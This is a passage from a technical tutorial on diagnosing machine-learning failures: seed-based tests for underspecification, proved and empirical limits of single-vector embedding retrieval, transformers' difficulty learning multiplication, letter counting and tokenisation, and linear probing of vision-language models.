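| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |

Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD). The last column gives the infectious share at that moment, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). Both rows fit the first weeks of data equally well, but a health service would prepare very differently for each.

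D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from this model and fitted β and D to its early weeks by gradient descent, the step-by-step search that also trains neural networks. The formula was exactly right, so there was no representational limit, but the forecast still depended on the starting value of D. More precise counts for the same weeks would barely help. Epidemiologists instead use outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. Once they know that D is 10 days, a growth rate of 0.2 implies that β is 0.3.

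### Running the test

Nobody can write down all the equally good settings of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them:

1. Train several copies of the model, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail.
2. Confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal.
3. Run stress tests and compare the copies' scores.

Scores on any test with a limited number of cases will vary somewhat by luck, so the researchers make three checks. The spread of stress-test scores should be large compared with the spread of held-out scores, or with known differences between architectures. Held-out scores should not predict stress-test scores well, since otherwise the copies were not equally good. The copies should also differ in ways that random errors would not produce.

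#### Photographs

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the held-out test set, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's held-out score did not significantly predict its score on the pixelated images.

To look for systematic differences, the researchers used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The copies' scores on ObjectNet varied more than they would have if the same errors had been distributed randomly among them (p = 0.002). On the ordinary held-out test, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.203). Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

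The choice of seed still explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images. The average copy got 19.7% of them right, a fall of 56 points, and a copy two standard deviations above the average would get only about 24.5%. Most of the loss is common to all 50 copies. A seed test measures both this shared loss and the spread around it, and choosing the best copy can recover only some of the spread.

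#### Medical images

The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the seed of the final training stage. The copies' scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, so chance would produce some extra spread. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

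Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on skin type IV, the fourth of six from lightest to darkest, varied across the copies more than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the researchers, who call these results exploratory, tested four skin types, and at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time. They had only 109 photographs of the darker type V, too few for a reliable answer. A team whose test set contains little dark skin could easily miss this kind of instability.

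#### Gender and occupations

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, then a common starting point for language software. They trained it on general text five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 copies per task. One task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5%.

The stress test used sentences in which the wording settles the answer but a stereotype about occupations could mislead the model. The researchers compared each copy's gender associations with the real share of women in each occupation and found correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

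Copies with stronger gender associations were hardly more accurate. The rank correlation between association strength and accuracy was 0.08 for pronouns and 0.21 for sentence similarity, so a copy could score well without a strong association. But even the weakest associations were well above zero, which again points to a tendency that the copies share despite their differences.

Copies fine-tuned from the same version of BERT tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns. This supports the view that the differences are systematic. It also means a team that fine-tunes a ready-made language model and varies only the fine-tuning seed will miss part of the variation.

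The same design was also used to test language inference, including on several of the challenge sets that Liu and colleagues used for inoculation. Across copies, accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out test but varied much more on most challenge sets. An inoculation result from one copy may therefore depend partly on its random seed.

### Why underspecification is not a fourth cause

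Experiments on a small grammar problem show that changing the data, the architecture or the objective can determine which of the competing models training produces. Underspecification therefore doesn't belong beside data gaps, representational limits and misspecified objectives as a separate category.

The task is to turn a statement into a question, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The first produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the second produces the correct "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" Researchers leave sentences like this out of both the training data and the held-out test, so both rules score 100% on that test. They use these sentences as the stress test instead.

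In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) supplemented 100,000 ambiguous examples with 10,000 that fit only the correct rule. Their models then scored perfectly on the stress test.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives using only the ambiguous data. Models trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question averaged about 75% on the stress test, and some seeds reached 100%. With the other four objectives, such as predicting only the question, no seed reached 100% at the standard size. Predicting every word made models more likely to learn the correct rule but did not guarantee it.

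**Architecture.** McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, compared a network that processes words in order with one that processes a sentence as a tree of phrases. Over 100 seeds, the median stress-test score was 3% for the sequential network and 99% for the tree network. The tree network also received each sentence's correct grammatical structure, so the architecture was not the only difference. Giving the sequential network the same information as brackets raised its score only to 35%, and giving the tree network uninformative trees cut its score to 5%, so the high score required both the tree design and the grammatical information.

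Both networks could express either rule. When McCoy and colleagues trained them on data that unambiguously supported one rule, each network learned it and chose the right first word every time.

A failure on the ambiguous version therefore has several correct diagnoses, and the team can choose the easiest repair. The failure falls under the last term of the error formula, because unlimited examples from the deployment distribution would include questions on which the rules give different answers. Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. In the video game CoinRun, the coin lay at the end of every training level, so agents could earn the reward just by heading for the end of the level.

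### When all the copies agree

Agreement between copies is harder to interpret than divergence. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 copies on the question task without any sentences in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. All 50 got 100% on the held-out test, but none learned the correct rule. That rule also fits all the training data, so there was no structural conflict, though the rule of thumb would suggest one. The data were insufficient to determine the rule, and training led to the wrong one every time.

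When Qin and colleagues included interrupted statements in the training data for the model to repeat unchanged, most copies of the model learned to form questions correctly. An investigator who looked for missing data only among the questions would have overlooked these statements.

One way to tell a structural conflict from a shared habit is to remove the suspect feature, retrain, and check the held-out score. The score should fall in a structural conflict, because the feature carried information that the model needed, but it need not fall if the data left the answer open. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen versions relied to varying degrees on when staff ordered blood tests and which tests they ordered, practices that may differ between hospitals. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day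 did equally well on held-out records, so the model did not need that information.

Copies can also fail in the same way because the model is too small. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 copies of several sizes on the question task, with data that mostly encouraged the correct rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on the stress test. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some got 0%. A seed test on only the smaller models would not have revealed this split.

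A few copies may also agree by luck. If one training run in ten goes wrong, five copies have a 59% chance of all being sound. It takes 29 copies to have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad run.

Retraining with many seeds still samples only the models that one training recipe tends to produce. In the epidemic example, if every search had started from the same values, all the forecasts would have agreed even though the early counts were just as ambiguous. D'Amour and colleagues therefore regard their test as conservative and expect that varying other routine choices would reveal more differences. For a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genes, they varied which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers the model used. A thousand versions performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on other participants.

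Divergence can also be misleading. Some of Qin and colleagues' copies kept switching between the two rules during training while their held-out accuracy stayed constant, so two such copies may differ only because of when training stopped. Testing several saved versions of each copy would show whether it was still switching.

### Seed studies of language models

Few teams can afford to train a large language model dozens of times, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this disagreement may come from guessing, since models this small answer many questions wrongly.

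Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and only those two had sudden spikes in training loss. Developers can therefore find some bad runs by checking the training logs, before anyone designs a stress test.

Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. D'Amour and colleagues had interpreted similar variation in BERT as real. Their case is stronger because copies that shared the same general training resembled each other, which random measurement error would not explain.

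*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of copies trained with different seeds, using half of the PolyPythias seeds. Copies of the larger models grew more alike late in training, but copies of the smallest did not. For rare words, the copies' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. Disagreement between copies might therefore help to locate a data gap when the training text is secret. It would be only a hint, because predictions also diverged more on nouns and verbs than on words such as "the" and "of".

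The choice of seed can also change whether a fix appears to work. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests the effect of a preliminary round of training on artificial data, using three seeds of a model with three billion parameters. In each category of practical task, the effect had the same direction for all three seeds. On a grammar test, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with a single run could have concluded either that the extra training harmed grammar or that it helped.

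Zhao and colleagues tried a substitute for full retraining that takes less compute. They took an already trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training the whole model. They did this 80 times on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice questions, some copies scored near 0% because they could not produce an answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The training losses did not split into two groups. With more than 20% multiple-choice questions, or with a model three times as large, all the copies scored about 25% or higher.

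This method keeps most of what the original training produced, so it cannot show how a different seed in that training would have changed the model. The BERT experiments suggest that such changes can matter.

### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

Most ways of resolving an ambiguous training setup require someone to know which behaviour is at risk. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested an objective that does not require this knowledge.

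An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers for most training examples, those examples have a loss close to zero and contribute little to further learning. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). Because it has to model the whole input, it cannot reach a low loss from the shortcut alone.

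One of the tests was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group, such as land birds on water, was 32.2% with an ordinary classifier and 79.4% with a generative one, and held-out accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.8%. On four other benchmarks, accuracy on the worst group or on data from a new source rose by 8 to 19 points. On one of these, a set of celebrity portraits, an ordinary classifier did almost as well as the generative one (68.9% against 69.4%) when both hair-colour classes were given equal weight in training.

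The image comparisons changed the architecture as well as the objective, although enlarging the ordinary classifiers did not close the gap. A comparison on online comments was cleaner because both models had the same architecture and number of parameters. Changing the objective raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered held-out accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. Because the two models were not equally good on held-out data, this is not a pure case of underspecification. An ordinary classifier with a different architecture reached 53.3% on the worst group, which makes the gain look smaller.

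Li and colleagues also simulated data with one genuine feature and one shortcut. The generative approach barely used the shortcut after only 16 examples. But when they made the genuine feature four times as variable, it did worse than the ordinary method on both the held-out test and the worst group. It is also slow, because it must evaluate the input separately for every possible label. For images it has to repeat each evaluation with different random noise, and the researchers describe the amount of computation as currently impractical.

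## Testing for limits of the architecture

If a failure persists with more training examples and with every random seed tried, the architecture may be the cause. Either no parameter setting produces the right behaviour, or one does but ordinary training doesn't find it. In the second case, changing the training may be enough to fix the failure.

The claim that no setting of the architecture's parameters works needs a proof, because a failed search may have missed one that does. A single working setting refutes the claim, even if the team found it by training on the test answers. The claim that a working setting exists but ordinary training doesn't find it needs an example of such a setting in the same architecture, along with repeated failures of ordinary training on data that should have been sufficient.

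### A proved limit on search by embedding

Many search engines and AI assistants find documents by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of d numbers (a vector of dimension d) that a neural network computes from a text. In single-vector retrieval, the system stores one vector for each document, computes one for each query, and returns the k documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

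Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that if d is too small, some sets of documents cannot be the answer to any query. Suppose there are n documents, every vector has length 1, and similarity is the dot product, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose also that for every set S of k documents there is a query vector u_S that scores each document in S at least 2γ above each document outside it. The margin γ leaves room for noise in the scores. The proof has five steps:

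1. Take two different sets, S and T. Pick a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T, with vectors v_i and v_j.
2. The query u_S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and u_T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two gives (u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.
3. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and v_i − v_j has length at most 2. The vectors u_S and u_T are therefore at least 2γ apart.
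4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
5. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d. The small balls cannot have more volume than the large one, so C(n,k)γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, where C(n,k) is the number of possible sets.

Dividing by γ^d and taking logarithms gives

d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

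For example, 100 documents form 4,950 pairs. With γ = 0.1, the bound is log 4,950 / log 11 = 8.51 / 2.40 = 3.55, so the system needs at least 4 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 documents out of 10 million, it needs at least 4,257 dimensions, while the largest embeddings in research have roughly 4,096. No training data can overcome this limit, but it applies only if users may ask for every possible set.

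The result also depends heavily on the margin. If any positive gap will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, as S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, using an older theorem. For pairs, that means five dimensions. To see why, number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that documents 3 and 7 answer a query. The polynomial

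−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Its five coefficients can serve as the query vector, and the powers 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ of a document's number as the document vector. The dot product is then the value of the polynomial, which has the right sign for every document. The drawback is that the gaps become tiny once the vectors have length 1. For 100 documents, the guaranteed margin is only about 4 parts in 10 billion, so Weller and colleagues reasonably call the construction infeasible in practice.

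### Optimising directly on the answers

The bound gives a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions a system would need under the best possible conditions. They removed the neural network and the language, gave every document and query its own vector of random values, and adjusted those values directly to try to make each query return its correct pair. Because they trained and tested on the same answers, missing data could not explain a failure. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until they could no longer reach 100% accuracy.

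The search failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 47 documents with 12 and 99 documents with 18. A collection of 100 documents therefore needed more than 18 dimensions, over four times the lower bound. Based on a cubic curve fitted to the results, the breaking point for 4,096 dimensions would be about 250 million documents. Weller and colleagues concluded that real retrieval models will also fail where this search fails.

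The test still depends on a particular loss and a particular search, so that conclusion does not follow. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with two losses. InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues used, is lower when a query's relevant documents take a larger share of the total score across all documents. The sigmoid loss treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. With InfoNCE, the required dimension grew with the number of documents, as before. With the sigmoid loss, the search succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

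Bangachev and colleagues suggest that this is because the lowest possible sigmoid loss always corresponds to a correct arrangement of the vectors, which is not true of InfoNCE. The figure of 18 therefore depends on the loss as well as the geometry. Weller and colleagues had compared InfoNCE with two other losses and kept the best one, and they acknowledge that the sigmoid loss needs fewer dimensions when no margin is required. Their search was reasonable but still missed existing solutions, so a team should try several losses before treating a failed best-case run as evidence of a hard limit.

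The cubic curve has the same weakness. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the dimension needed for the largest possible margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), so the number of documents can grow exponentially with the dimension, far faster than a cube. Their theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so it does not give the exact capacity of a 4,096-dimensional system.

### The LIMIT test

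Weller and colleagues also built a test in plain English, called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, such as quokkas. Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

The usual score is recall, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the top results.

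| System | Representation of a text | Recall in top 2 | Recall in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embeddings | One vector of 3,072 numbers | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector for each token | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | Weighted word counts | 85.7% | 93.6% |

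BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, does well because the query and the right documents share a word. On a small version of LIMIT with only the 46 relevant documents, replacing the liked items with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, read all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. Reading everything is too slow for a large collection, so systems normally use such models only to re-rank the results of a faster search.

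LIMIT is also unlike most search tasks. It scored 28 on a measure of how much the answers to different queries overlap, while four other collections scored below 0.6. Systems' scores on LIMIT showed no obvious correlation with their scores on BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests. A system's low score on LIMIT is therefore weak evidence that it will fail at ordinary searches.

#### Unfamiliar data or too few dimensions

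Weller and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they had never seen documents like these. They fine-tuned a single-vector model on about 2,000 similar examples with different likes, and recall in the top 10 reached only 2.8%. When they fine-tuned it on the test queries instead, recall in the top 2 reached 96.5% with 1,024 dimensions and 85.5% with 32. They inferred that unfamiliar data had not caused the failures.

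The second result counts against the paper's own explanation. If a real single-vector model can get 96.5% of LIMIT right, the architecture can represent nearly all the answers, so too few dimensions cannot be the main reason models of the same size or larger score below 5%. The fine-tuned model failed to learn a rule from some queries that also worked on others.

S and colleagues attribute low scores on LIMIT to unfamiliar data and to a mismatch between similarity and what LIMIT counts as relevant. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on some of LIMIT's queries and tested it on the rest. Its recall in the top 10 rose from about 1% to 40%.

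Much of that gain may come from a shortcut. The same 46 documents answer both the training and the test queries, so a model could learn to rank them first for any query. Ranking them first in random order would give recall of 4% in the top 2, 22% in the top 10 and 100% in the top 50. The fine-tuned model scored 12%, 40% and 100%. Better evidence that training can teach the task comes from a different run, in which the model trained on queries that named two likes. It reached 57% in the top 10 but only 86% in the top 50, so it had not merely learned to rank the 46 documents first.

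The cleanest test is to train different architectures on the same queries. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a single-vector model and a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each token, on LIMIT. Both got every training query right, but on held-out queries the single-vector model had a recall of 6.8% and the multi-vector model 99.8%. A multi-vector model compares each token of the query with each token of the document, so it can match a word such as "quokkas" directly. Missing examples cannot fully explain the single-vector model's failure, because the same examples were enough for the multi-vector model.

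LIMIT therefore gives little support to the claim that no setting exists, and much more to the claim that training does not find one that works on new queries. Changing the training examples helped somewhat, but changing the architecture helped far more. When S and colleagues fine-tuned their models on LIMIT, the multi-vector model also lost less performance elsewhere. Its recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions, fell from 83% to 82%, while the single-vector model's fell from 63% to 38%.

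#### Testing an existing search index

Wikum and colleagues offer a best-case test that suits a deployed system better. They leave the stored document vectors alone and look, for each query, for any vector x that would return the right documents. It has to satisfy

x·(v_p − v_q) > 0

for every relevant document p and every irrelevant document q. This is a convex problem, which means that the search cannot get stuck at a solution that only looks best from nearby. A failure to find a perfect vector is therefore more informative here than in the test with free document vectors. The method handled collections of about 500,000 documents in two to four hours.

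Across 20 datasets, the stored document vectors allowed recall of at least 95% on nearly every task. The networks that turn queries into vectors rarely achieved more than 50%, even after fine-tuning. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions that share few words with their answers, two fine-tuned models averaged 96% and 98% on training queries but 15% and 25% on new ones. A team with similar results would gain little from larger document vectors and should first improve how queries are turned into vectors.

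The search for x uses the right answers, so the test shows only that a good vector exists for each query, not that any network of reasonable size could compute it from the query's words.

Some retrieval tasks do exceed what a practical single vector can represent. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had not ruled out that one vector as long as all of a multi-vector model's vectors combined might do just as well. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) rules this out for ranking. It constructs queries and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while multi-vector representations grow only polynomially. On its benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector ones. Because the proof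 and the experiments agree, a representational limit is a much better diagnosis here than it was for LIMIT.

### Multiplication: a solution that training misses

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a clearer example of a task that an architecture can do but does not learn by ordinary training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 80,800 examples, each with two numbers and their product. It got fewer than 1% of new products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and neither did using a 12-layer model.

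The researchers then trained the same two-layer design with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example included written working as well as the question and answer. After each pass, they deleted a little more of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model got 100% of new multiplication problems right without writing any working. So the architecture could do the task with the right parameters, even though it had seemed incapable of it.

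To find out what ordinary training had missed, Bai and colleagues looked at how each digit of a product depends on the digits of the two numbers. Counting from the right, starting at 0, a_i is digit i of one number and b_j is digit j of the other. The running sum ĉ_k for position k is the sum of all products a_i × b_j for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the previous position. Its last digit is digit k of the answer, and the rest is the next carry.

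For 12 × 34, the steps are:

- **Position 0:** 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8 and carry 0.
- **Position 1:** 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- **Position 2:** 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Write 4, which gives 408.

The middle digits of a long product depend on many pairs of digits at once. The ordinary model quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and eventually the third, but never the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time, the ordinary model's predictions for the middle digits did not respond to some of the earlier digits that should have affected them, while the successful model's predictions did.

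This pointed to a smaller change in the training. The researchers kept the questions and answers and added a second term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (error in predicting ĉ_k)

Here λ sets the weight of the new term, which trains the model so that a linear readout from its second layer can recover each running sum. With this term added, the two-layer model got 99% of products right.

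A model that multiplied perfectly would also have achieved the lowest possible ordinary loss, so the original loss was correctly specified. Training settled on a poor solution, and the extra term led it to a better one. This is therefore the milder kind of representational limit, and changing the training signal fixed it without new questions or layers. However, this fix works only where somebody knows the right intermediate quantity.

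The experiment is weaker evidence about the role of data, because all the training runs used the same number of examples and so don't show how many more the ordinary method would have needed. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a language model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. That is still a failure for arithmetic, but it is far above 1%, which suggests that "transformers can't learn multiplication" is too strong.

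*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) objects that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is compatible with the result of Bai and colleagues, who also found a solution by changing something other than the amount of data. A team can therefore also try changing the input format before it gives up on a task.

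### Tokens and letter counting

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, and a language model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. When chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a common explanation was that the tokens hid the letters. If so, the failure would be a limit of the input encoding, like the skin classifier's loss of texture when it shrinks a photograph.

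Tokens do not discard the letters, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a model could in principle count them exactly. The number of r's in a text is the sum of the numbers of r's in its tokens. There are finitely many possible tokens, so a model could store the count for each one and add up the counts for the tokens in the text. If the tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

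The model still has to learn how each token is spelled, because the number it receives does not contain the spelling. It may fail because its training text seldom spelled out the token, which would be a data gap, or because training never led it to add the counts.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of four to ten letters. The best was GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. It counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, but found the position of the letter's first occurrence only 65% of the time and its last occurrence 63%. For counting, the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether the models were right (−0.05 on average). The true count (−0.31) and word length (−0.21) correlated more strongly. GPT-4o was worse at locating a letter inside a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25.

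These correlations make tokenisation a plausible cause of errors about position but a doubtful cause of errors in counting. Changing the tokens would be a stronger test. S and colleagues did something similar for retrieval by replacing the likes in LIMIT with dissimilar words that were each a single token. The multi-vector model's recall in the top 2 rose from 27% to 97%, while the single-vector model's recall in the top 10 rose only from about 1% to 3%. Because the new words were also less alike in meaning, tokenisation may not explain the whole improvement.

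Small open models have done much worse at counting than GPT-4o. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1. A model that lacks the count and one that encodes it but fails to use it could both score this way, so telling them apart requires probing.

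By late 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly but could still get slight variations wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows mistakes that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made in November 2025 on misspelled and made-up words. It also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. A correct answer to a famous question may therefore mean only that the model has learned that answer.

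The examples came from a few attempts to fool the models, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A team can check whether its current model has the problem by testing it on new words, first asking for the count directly, then asking the model to spell out each word before counting. If spelling out the words fixes the errors, the model can spell them and count their letters but does not reliably do both in one step. The team can then change the instructions or let the model run code instead of changing the tokeniser.

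### What theoretical limits on transformers assume

Mathematical results about what transformers cannot do can suggest a representational limit, but their assumptions differ. The embedding bound relies only on geometry, and it holds for any single-vector system that must return every set of k documents with the stated margin.

Wikum and colleagues prove a limit on learning instead. They construct a retrieval task in which hidden combinations of keywords determine the right documents, and which a small network could perform perfectly. They then show that learning methods that use the training data only through averages, such as the average error over a batch, would need exponentially many steps to do meaningfully better than chance. Under certain conditions, these methods include the usual way of training neural networks. The proof does not assume that any other problem is hard. Because the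 task is artificial, the result shows that training can fail to find good settings even when they exist, but not that this caused the failures on BRIGHT or LIMIT.

Other results are conditional, of the form "if a certain problem is hard for every computer, then no transformer of this kind can solve this task efficiently". A common assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The strong form of the hypothesis is also false, because it implies the original.

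Bounds that relied on either form have lost that support. Transformers may still be unable to do the tasks in question, because a false premise leaves a theorem's conclusion undecided. Some of the bounds may be provable from a weaker assumption, such as P ≠ NP, which is still open. Until someone proves a bound this way, an investigator should not cite it as a reason to abandon an architecture. Arguments that treat a transformer as a shallow circuit need the same check if they assume, without proof, that such circuits cannot solve a given problem.

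Even a correct bound of this kind usually describes how difficulty grows with input length, so it may not apply to a failure at one fixed size. There are only 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a large enough model could store every product. Bai and colleagues' two-layer model failed at that size for a reason that no theorem about growth could have revealed. They found the reason by comparing the model with a copy that succeeded.

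## Probing: does the model hold information that it fails to use?

Most investigators have no successful copy to compare with the failing model, but they can examine the failing model's internal activations. They train a probe to predict the right answer from those activations, then test it on cases the model got wrong. If the probe succeeds, the input contained the information and the earlier layers preserved it, so the fault probably lies later in the model. If the probe fails, the information may be absent.

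### How a linear probe works

A neural network turns each input into a series of activations, one list of numbers for each layer, and computes its answer from the last list. To probe a layer, an investigator takes three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled inputs without changing its parameters, and record the activations h at that layer.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from h. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and answers "yes" if the result is positive. Training adjusts only w and b.
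3. Test the probe on new inputs, and look separately at those the model got wrong.

The probe is simple so that it can compute little on its own. A large network trained on the activations might learn to solve the task from scratch, and its success would then show nothing about what the original model had computed.

Suppose a team probes the skin classifier, using pathology results as labels, and tests the probe on 100 new melanomas on dark skin.

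| | Classifier flags the mole | Classifier misses the mole |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects melanoma | 57 | 30 |
| Probe does not | 3 | 10 |

The classifier missed 40 melanomas, and the probe detected 30 of those. Better cameras are unlikely to be the right fix for these 30, because the photographs already contained enough information to detect them. The probe may have missed the other 10 because a measurement was missing, an early layer discarded the texture, or the information was in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe also missed three melanomas that the classifier caught.

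The table shows roughly where in the model the fault lies, but not why training produced it. The later layers may fail to use the signs of melanoma on dark skin because of a data gap or because of the "biopsied" label, and a probe trained on pathology results would succeed in either case.

### Visual information that the language model overlooks

Probing has been most informative for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into activations, and a projector converts these into input for a language model, which writes the answer. A wrong answer could come from any of these three parts.

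Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested open models on six visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The full models did much worse than a direct readout of their own vision encoders, and often little better than chance. Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **The information gets lost on the way.** Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder, so it does not.
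- **The wording of the question is at fault.** The researchers trained up to ten extra input vectors to put in front of the question. This helped a little, with most of the gain coming from the first few.
- **The language model does not use the information.** They fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and fine-tuning the language model helped most.

The probes are better evidence for the last explanation than the fine-tuning is. The language model usually has most of the parameters, so fine-tuning it also provides the most capacity for learning the task from scratch.

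#### How many errors come from each source

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated the share of errors in which the model held the information it needed to answer correctly. They used 6,074 photographs of crowded scenes and asked two models with seven billion parameters, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, for the colour, material or shape of one object. The models chose from a fixed list, such as 11 colours.

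Their probe uses the language model's own output layer, which normally turns the final activations into a score for every word. They applied it to each patch of the picture at every layer and counted how many of the other colours the right colour outranked. They averaged these counts over the object's patches to get one number per layer, and a small classifier combined the numbers. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object. In both models, the picture comes before the question, so the patch activations cannot contain hints from the question.

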